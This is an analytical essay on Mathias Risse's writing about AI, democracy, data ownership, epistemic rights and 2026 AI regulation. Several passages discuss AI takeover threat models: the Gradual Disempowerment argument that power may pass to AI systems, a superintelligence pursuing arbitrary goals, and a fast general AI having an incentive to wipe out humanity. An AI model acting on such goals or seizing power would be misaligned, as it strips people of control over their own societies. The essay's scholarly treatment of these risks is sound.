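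The posts about lost pets make Risse's comparison with parks more apt than he says. People go to a park for their own reasons and meet their neighbours there, and a network only for civic debate would probably attract few of them. The large platforms still have far more traffic, however. Bluesky, the best-known alternative for people who left X, gets about 148 million visits a month, compared with 4.5 billion for X. Local networks also connect people with their neighbours more than with a remote government, so they can ease the distant-state problem only if someone with power, like the Vermont broadcaster, listens to what people write there.

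### Surveillance and unexplained decisions

In politics, Risse is concerned about what officials can learn about citizens and how they use that information. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures revealed how much American intelligence agencies could learn from phones, email and browsers. Welfare offices often use AI to watch claimants and restrict their benefits instead of offering more help. Algorithms also influence decisions on parole, mortgages and jobs, often in ways that nobody can explain. This is a problem for democracy because citizens are entitled to reasons, and a person who doesn't know the reason for a decision can hardly challenge it. These systems can also repeat past discrimination because they learn from records of how people have fared.

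China's social credit system is Risse's main example of what an autocracy can do with such tools. The chapter describes it as one broad system that gathers information about individuals and uses it to decide what they may do. Risse is more careful in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* (2026), where he writes that Western accounts often mistake the system for a single national score, when it is a patchwork of blacklists for specific violations, compliance systems for companies, and local experiments that vary enormously. He still objects that the state evaluates people automatically, with consequences for their travel, work and access to services, and gives them few ways to appeal.

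The correction makes the example more useful to Risse. If the harm comes from automatic penalties without a proper appeal, then democracies aren't safe just because they have no single national score, since an opaque welfare algorithm can do some of the same harm.

### What became of Iceland's constitution and vTaiwan

Risse balances these dangers with hopeful examples, including Iceland and Taiwan. After the 2008 financial crisis, Iceland set up a council of 25 citizens to write a new constitution. In 2011 the council published its drafts online and took comments through social media. In a non-binding referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of voters supported using the council's text as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it.

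vTaiwan, which civic-minded programmers and the Taiwanese government started in 2014, achieved more. It used Polis, software in which people vote on one another's short statements but cannot reply to them, which leaves little room for quarrels. Polis groups people who vote alike and shows which statements win support across the groups. In 2015 a discussion of Uber produced broad agreement on points such as insurance and proper licences, and the government used them in new rules. However, the government had no obligation to follow vTaiwan's recommendations, and activity fell away after about 2018.

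Newer projects have the same weakness. George and Klaus describe Engaged California, in which the state collects residents' views on an online platform and uses AI to help interpret them. Zuckerman reports that, according to the media scholar Eric Gordon, governments already gather enormous amounts of such input but rarely make it central to policy. Gordon hopes AI will help them listen by turning large collections of comments in many languages into something officials can use. This would help where officials ignore comments because there are too many to read, but Iceland's parliament had only one document to consider.

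### Whether politicians lack information or incentives

Risse's larger complaint is about unequal political influence. He cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Larry Bartels for the claim that American policy shows virtually no correlation with the wishes of low- and middle-income citizens where these differ from those of the affluent. Gilens took about 1,800 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on proposed policy changes and checked whether the government made each change within four years. Support among the affluent helped predict the outcome, but when the groups disagreed, support among everyone else hardly did. Bartels found a similar pattern in the votes of US senators.

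The main challenge is that middle-income and rich Americans seldom disagree. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed Gilens's data and found that the two groups wanted the same thing on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Gilens can reply that people have no influence of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. That is fair, but the near-even split still makes "virtually no correlation" a misleading description of how often the middle class loses. The poor did worse, so Risse's claim is better supported for them.

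Risse infers that well-designed AI could strengthen democracy considerably by giving politicians "a more precise image of what citizens need" and improving communication with voters. Gilens's data give some reason to doubt this, because they come from opinion polls, which means politicians could often have found out what poorer citizens wanted. Politicians more plausibly ignored these citizens because of campaign donations, lobbying and low turnout among the poor, and AI that analyses databases changes none of these.

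Information sometimes changes how legislators vote. In a field experiment in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. But these legislators already had a reason to please the majority in their district and hadn't known what it wanted. Politicians who have little to fear from poorer voters could instead use better information to work out which voters they can safely ignore.

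AI is more likely to change politicians' incentives when citizens use it to watch them. Risse mentions Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public online sources to expose abuses of power, but he presents it as one success among many. Bellingcat's approach fits the problem Gilens and Bartels describe better than his proposal to inform politicians, because exposure can hurt politicians who ignore people.

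### When elites no longer need workers

On the economy, Risse starts from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that capitalism tends to increase inequality because the return on capital usually exceeds economic growth. Owners' wealth therefore grows faster than wages. Matthew Rognlie replied in 2015 that the long-term rise in capital's share of income came from housing, which makes it harder to blame technology companies. But Risse's worry about AI can still be justified, because if machines replace workers, income moves from wages to the owners of the machines, whether or not Piketty is right about capitalism in general.

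Risse also draws on Shoshana Zuboff's idea of surveillance capitalism. Companies such as Google first collected data to improve their services, then used it to predict what people would do, and finally to influence it for profit. Zuboff contrasts Big Brother, who wanted total control, with "Big Other", the devices through which companies seek certainty about behaviour. The small effect of personal data in Hackenburg's experiments gives reason to doubt that companies can control people as well as Zuboff fears, at least in politics. Her point about ownership doesn't depend on such control, since the companies profit from records of people's lives even if they predict behaviour imperfectly.

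Risse's most original economic argument is that ordinary people might become dispensable. Economies based on land or factories needed many workers, and factories also needed customers, so losing too many of these people would have hurt elites. In an economy based on data and AI, elites may need neither the workers nor the customers. People without a useful role might then matter politically only because someone has to pacify them. This argument resembles a part of Stasavage's theory that Risse's summary omits, but it concerns workers rather than soldiers.

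Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument in much more detail. They distinguish deliberate control, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence people have simply because economies and states cannot run without them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies with one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to care about them.

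In Risse's argument a human elite keeps control, while Kulveit and colleagues think that power may pass to the AI systems themselves. They argue that companies and states that keep humans in charge will lose to competitors that delegate more to AI, so even the people at the top come under pressure to hand over decisions. Redistributing the elite's wealth would largely address Risse's concern, but it would not return decisions to humans if AI systems had taken control.

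### The evidence on jobs in 2026

Workers are not dispensable yet. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of several million American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment had grown by about 4 per cent since November 2022, compared with 6 per cent overall. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people their age in less exposed occupations, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and they do not claim that AI caused it.

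*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be true, since young people who miss out on a job exposed to AI may take another. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. For comparison, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026, and that the unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 a year earlier.

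Citizens therefore still have the leverage Risse expects them to lose, and could use it now. This does not refute his argument, which is about a future in which AI does most of the work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance to change the course of events. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, gives an example of such resistance. In 2026, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the United States went against development. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The votes show that such influence has not yet worked locally, though a company that loses in one county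 can build in another.

### Whether AI still resembles a road network

The power of the companies also tests Risse's claim that AI is political in the way roads are, not in the way atomic energy is. In 2021 he followed the futurist Amy Webb in naming nine companies, six American and three Chinese, that drove the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, so newcomers could still become leading developers, but they needed enormous sums to do it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had more than doubled every year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Risse himself says in his 2026 commentary that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and that computing power is similarly concentrated. Jedlička adds that these companies have close ties to finance and defence agencies, which sounds much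 like the elite that Winner thought atomic energy required.

AI still differs from atomic energy. Winner thought that atomic energy needs such an elite because its materials are too dangerous to leave unguarded, so no change of ownership would remove the need. AI is concentrated mainly because it is expensive, and governments can pay for it, as they do for roads. George and Klaus mention that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have called for publicly funded AI, and Zuckerman sees promise in "sovereign AI", which countries would run on their own servers. The difference would shrink if models became so dangerous that governments had to restrict who could hold them.

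Open-weight models further weaken the comparison with atomic energy. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can run and modify it. Hackenburg's team took a small open model from Meta and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching a far larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o. A local newspaper or civic group could therefore have capable AI without a large company's permission, but so could a propagandist, and no public authority could easily take it back.

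Even so, people who download a model do not control which models are released next. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, and most exist because a rich company chose to release them and could stop doing so. Risse's comparison with roads works well for using AI, and the public projects he recommends rarely need the most advanced systems. Building the leading models is much more like atomic energy. His economic worries are mostly about who owns these models, which is where the comparison with roads is weakest.

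## Human rights, long-term futures and Risse's later work

Risse ends the chapter by looking beyond AI as a tool of companies and governments. He borrows the term Life 3.0 from the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into stages by how much of itself it can design. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, changes only by evolving. Humans are Life 2.0 because their bodies evolved but they learn most of what they know and can redesign their culture. Life 3.0 could also redesign its physical form. It might consist of genetically enhanced humans, cyborgs, uploaded brains and algorithms built into machines of every kind.

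Risse asks whether humans would keep control of such a world and, if they did, whether it would have democracies or whether some people would subjugate everyone else. He also asks whether new intelligent entities should take part in government, and what they would have to be like. He leaves these questions open in the chapter but partly answers them in other work.

### Why technologists are not natural champions of democracy

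Risse doesn't expect machines to relieve people of the effort of governing themselves. He quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1964 that the future would be an ever harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not "a comfortable hammock" in which robots wait on people.

Risse then draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She used "action" to mean what people say and do among others, which reveals who they are and gives rise to stories. In her view, scientists act on nature and not within "the web of human relationships", so their work lacks this kind of meaning. Risse thinks democracy is above all a way of life that benefits from action in Arendt's sense. He concludes that technologists are "no natural champions of, nor even qualified advisers to, democracy", although he expects democracies to need computer scientists increasingly.

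This fits badly with the rest of the chapter. If a ballot's design decides who can vote, its designer is acting within human relationships, whether or not she thinks so. That is a better reason than Arendt's for technologists to study ethics and political thought, as Risse advises. It also allows for exceptions, such as the programmers who helped start vTaiwan, who were surely qualified to advise a democracy on some matters.

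### What humans and intelligent machines would owe each other

Risse wrote about AI and human rights before he wrote about AI and democracy. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, Risse (2018) starts from the assumption behind human rights that human life deserves more protection than other life, and argues that intelligent machines would call this assumption into question. In the version published in *Human Rights Quarterly*, Risse (2019) sorts the challenges by time. In the short term, technology affects almost every right in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example through algorithms that discriminate. In the medium term, changes in work could cast doubt on many people's status as participants in society, a worry that returns in the chapter's argument about dispensable workers. In the long term, people might share the world with machines that are more intelligent,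 and perhaps morally better, than they are.

Risse called this last possibility highly speculative. He said in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2019) that general AI might never exist, but that the overwhelming majority of experts seemed to expect it within two decades, so people should think about it while it was still only a possibility.

Whether machines could have moral status depends partly on what a mind is. Risse argues that if a mind is only a complex algorithm, people may eventually have little choice but to grant some machines the same status as humans. If consciousness is something more, machines might not be moral agents, but they could still own property and be held responsible for crimes, as companies can. People's feelings about machines may change before philosophers agree. In 2007 a US colonel called off a test of a mine-clearing robot as inhumane because the robot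 kept crawling as it lost its legs one at a time.

In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, Risse (2019) adds that some machines will quite plausibly have some moral status, perhaps lower than that of humans, and that societies may have to integrate them into political life. This partly answers the chapter's question about sharing government. But moral status does not by itself justify a vote, since children have it and cannot vote. If a program could copy itself, it would also be unclear how to apply the rule of one vote each.

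Risse and Livingston (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, also ask what superintelligent machines would owe humans. In the 2018 article Risse treats this as a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought reason does not determine anyone's goals, so a superintelligence could want almost anything, such as to make as many paperclips as possible. Kant tried to derive morality from reason. In Risse's rough version of the argument, things have value only because rational beings choose them. Anyone who values anything must therefore value the capacity to choose, and it would be inconsistent to violate the same capacity in others. If Kant is right, a superintelligence might be a model of good behaviour.

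Risse observes that many intelligent philosophers reject Kant's argument, and he leaves open whether it is right. He therefore wants developers to align the values of AI systems with human values long before anyone builds a superintelligence. This is sensible, because alignment would help whether or not Kant is right.

### Rights for knowers and knowns

The chapter mentions epistemic rights in one sentence about digital public infrastructure. Risse developed the idea in a separate 2021 paper. Epistemic rights protect people as "knowers", who seek information, and as "knowns", whom others have information about. He proposes them as part of a fourth generation of human rights. Scholars commonly distinguish three earlier generations: civil and political rights; economic, social and cultural rights; and collective rights such as self-determination.

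Risse divides knowers and knowns into individual and collective roles and asks what each role needs for people's welfare, autonomy, dignity and self-government. He restated the list in a 2025 commentary and added a right to be forgotten.

| Role | What it means | Main rights Risse wants to add or strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knower | A person who seeks information | Education that includes digital literacy; measures by governments and companies against the systematic spread of falsehoods |
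| Collective knower | A person who helps to maintain society's standards of inquiry | Participation in designing the systems that collect and use data |
| Individual known | A person about whom others have information | Protection of personal data; a right to be forgotten, so that searches eventually stop showing some information; protection against deepfakes |
| Collective known | A person whose data contribute to patterns about a group | Substantial and broadly shared control over collected data |

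The Universal Declaration already covers some of this by protecting privacy, free expression, education and participation in science and culture. Risse considers control over collected data the most important addition, because nobody in 1948 could have gathered or used data on the present scale.

The riskiest item on the list is the right to measures against falsehoods. Somebody has to decide what is false, and a government with that power could use it against critics, which would worsen the problem of an overbearing executive. Risse sees part of this danger, and in the 2023 book he argues against a comprehensive right to truth because people also need stories and beliefs that give their lives meaning. But even a narrower right would need courts or regulators independent of the government, and Risse offers the list as a manifesto without working out such institutions.

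For Life 3.0, Risse proposes a further right to exercise "genuinely human intelligence", even among far more capable minds. To explain why those minds would respect this right, he appeals to Bertrand Russell and Ronald Dworkin. Russell thought that humans give meaning to a godless universe through their power to understand and criticise it. Dworkin found value in the complexity of human life and the care that goes into each life. Risse hopes that a superintelligence would recognise this value, especially because human minds made its existence possible.

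Risse gives a good reason for doubt in his earlier article, where he writes that animals also have astounding capacities and that humans have mostly not responded with respect. A superintelligence could admire human minds and still deny humans any rights, so Risse's argument depends on the dispute between Hume and Kant that he left open.

### Who should control data

Risse says in the chapter that the future economy will depend heavily on who controls or owns data. He sets out his view of who should do so in *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns* (Risse, 2021) and extends it in his 2023 book. He rejects the popular comparisons of data with oil or labour. One person's data also reveal things about family, friends and people with similar habits, and are worth little until someone combines them with other people's. Private ownership of personal data would therefore be hard to implement and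 would not cover most of what makes data valuable.

Risse instead proposes collective ownership of the patterns, drawing on Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist who argued that nobody could own the high seas. He writes that if societies understood data this way, the internet should presumably look very different.

Risse uses Grotius to deny that a company owns these patterns merely because it collected them. Grotius's argument is less helpful for deciding who may use them. He argued that the sea should be open to everyone, but a database open to everyone would also be open to the police and propagandists. Someone must limit access, and if the government does so, collective ownership could create records useful to a future autocrat. Risse demands broadly shared control to prevent this, but that requires an institution that can refuse requests from both ministers and companies.

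Collective ownership of data could still help with the economic concern raised in the chapter. A worker whom a company no longer needs has little to bargain with. A whole population's data might provide bargaining power that one person's data would not, if companies had to pay for the data or accept conditions on their use.

### Kehlenbach's objection to public reason

In the 2023 book Risse relies on the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Citizens of a free society have different religions and philosophies, so Rawls thought they should justify important political decisions with reasons that people of differing outlooks can accept. Risse wants to develop this idea for an age in which people increasingly disagree about how to establish the truth. Eggert (2025), in a review that shares the book's title, *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, sees the book's deeper concern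 as the ambitions of political philosophy itself. One of those ambitions is Risse's hope that public reason might one day help humans and intelligent machines agree on how to live together.

E. Stefan Kehlenbach, a reviewer at the University at Albany, doubts that public reason can guide technological change. Risse writes that technology "delineates what possibilities of being human are available", and he expects Life 3.0 to change how people understand life. Kehlenbach asks why public reason would survive such a change. Rawls's ideas about justice might no longer apply, or people might no longer be able to conceive of them. Kehlenbach calls Risse's view technological determinism because it seems to treat progress as following a fixed course that society can neither steer nor foresee. He prefers the approach of Rogers Brubaker, who treats technology and society as shaping each other and blames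 companies more than technical progress.

Kehlenbach is wrong about determinism, at least with regard to the chapter. Risse begins it with Winner, who rejected determinism, and Risse's history of the ballot concerns a technology that legislators deliberately changed. Technology can open some possibilities and close others while people still choose among them. But the objection does not depend on determinism. People could freely choose every new technology and still lose the ability to reason together, for example by always letting AI find their common ground.

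Risse's best reply would appeal to timing, since he wants people to secure epistemic rights in the last stage of Life 2.0, before any machine can claim a place in politics. Better education and a say in the design of data systems would help preserve public reason during the transition. Humans would also know, as he points out, that they were entering Life 3.0, so they could debate the change as it happened. Because Rawls designed public reason for people who disagree deeply, new outlooks would not necessarily destroy it.

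This reply works reasonably well if AI develops slowly, but progress since 2021 has left less time for such preparations. According to Kehlenbach, Risse himself thinks that a fast-developing general AI would have an incentive to wipe out humanity. Kehlenbach suspects that much talk of general AI is marketing that distracts from present problems. Companies do stand to gain from such talk, but the recent progress is real and makes his question more urgent.

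Rawls followed Hume in assuming that questions of justice arise among people of roughly similar powers. Because none of them can dominate the rest, they have a practical reason to justify themselves to one another. Even after a slow transition, a superintelligence would lack that reason unless Kant was right or its designers had given it suitable values. Public reason can therefore help people decide whether and how to build such machines, but Risse gives no good reason to expect it to bind the machines afterwards.

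### Eisenhower's warning and the inauguration of 2025

In the chapter, Risse recalls President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address, which warned of a "military-industrial complex" and of public policy becoming captive to a "scientific-technological elite". Risse notes that AI had military connections from the start, since the US Office of Naval Research partly funded the 1956 Dartmouth summer project. At the time this was a brief historical remark, and he wrote that existing democracies were in no imminent danger.

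Risse was much more alarmed in his 2025 commentary, written barely ten days after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Joe Biden had just warned of an oligarchy in his farewell address. At the inauguration, the leaders of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, X and Apple had more prominent seats than Trump's cabinet nominees. Trump had repealed Biden's order requiring developers of risky AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Risse saw a fusion of economic and political power in the hands of people whose companies collect and profit from data. But he advised against dwelling on comparisons with Vladimir Putin's oligarchs or with Germany in 1933, because power in the United States was still widely dispersed.

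The comparison with Eisenhower needs some adjustment. Eisenhower worried about researchers who depended on government contracts, whereas the companies at the inauguration had enormous fortunes of their own. He thought statesmen should keep such groups in balance, which is harder when the statesmen are their allies. Risse's remedy, epistemic rights, has the same weakness, since governments would have to enforce them against companies they are close to. Risse accepts that a list of rights is not enough and that "what it takes to make these matters a reality is a movement".

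### Three conditions for regulating AI

In his 2026 commentary, Risse asks which governments could make AI serve human rights. He argues that a government needs three things together. The first is governance reach, the practical capacity to make and enforce rules for the main developers and users of AI. The second is technological power, which means having much of the leading AI development, computing equipment and data within its jurisdiction. The third is a credible commitment to rights, backed by institutions, that restrains both the state and the market.

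In Risse's view, China lacks a commitment to rights, the United States lacks governance, and the European Union lacks technological power, so each has at most two of the three. He calls this a trilemma, though he concedes that one government could in principle have all three. The real dilemma is for other countries, which have to position themselves between three flawed models.

China fits the scheme well. Its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law resembles European law on paper and protects citizens' data from companies, but there is no meaningful independent check on the state's own access to that data. Hong Kong had stronger courts and a freer press than the mainland, and Risse takes its recent history to show that local protections last only until they threaten party control.

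American law in late 2026 fits less well. Congress has not passed a general law on the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three major proposals, none enacted. The states have done more. The Paypers (November 2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that a California law in force since January requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and that New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws provide some of the governance Risse found missing, but they mainly concern safety and do little about privacy or discrimination.

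The federal government can also regulate AI when it wants to. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). A government that can control who rents computers abroad has plenty of governance reach, if reach is a capacity, as Risse defines it. It lacks the will to use that capacity for human rights. Risse admits that the United States has serious deficits in its commitment to rights, and by his own definitions those deficits describe its problem better than missing governance does. American courts and elections still restrain the state in ways that Chinese institutions do not.

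The EU's commitment to rights also looks weaker than it did when Risse praised its AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover AI in hiring, policing, migration and essential services, where mistakes can seriously harm people. Yet the same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people from 2 December 2026. The ban goes further than Risse did in the 2023 book, where he argued that the law should target the distribution of deepfakes and not their private use.

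The ban also shows that a government can regulate some uses of AI without building the leading models, because it can keep a product off its market. Technological power matters more for rules about how companies train those models, since most of that training happens outside Europe. Risse goes too far in treating such power as necessary for all regulation that serves human rights.

### A moratorium without a route

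Risse says in the same commentary that a global moratorium on developing frontier AI would be sensible. He admits that without a theory of how to achieve one, this "is not a prescription; it is a wish". He considers other international commitments more achievable: mandatory reporting of serious AI failures, as in aviation; a fund to help poorer countries govern AI; a ban on exporting AI for mass surveillance; and a ban on letting weapons kill without a human decision. On surveillance exports, he cites a 2019 finding that at least 75 countries already had Chinese AI surveillance technology.

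He argues for acting soon by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could negotiate limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s partly because few countries had them yet. The comparison supports urgency, but it also suggests that a moratorium would need a way to check that everyone complies. The American chip licences suggest that governments could track the computing power that frontier AI requires. But the United States currently uses the licences to restrict China's access to that power, and China has little reason to join a control system that its main rival runs for its own advantage.
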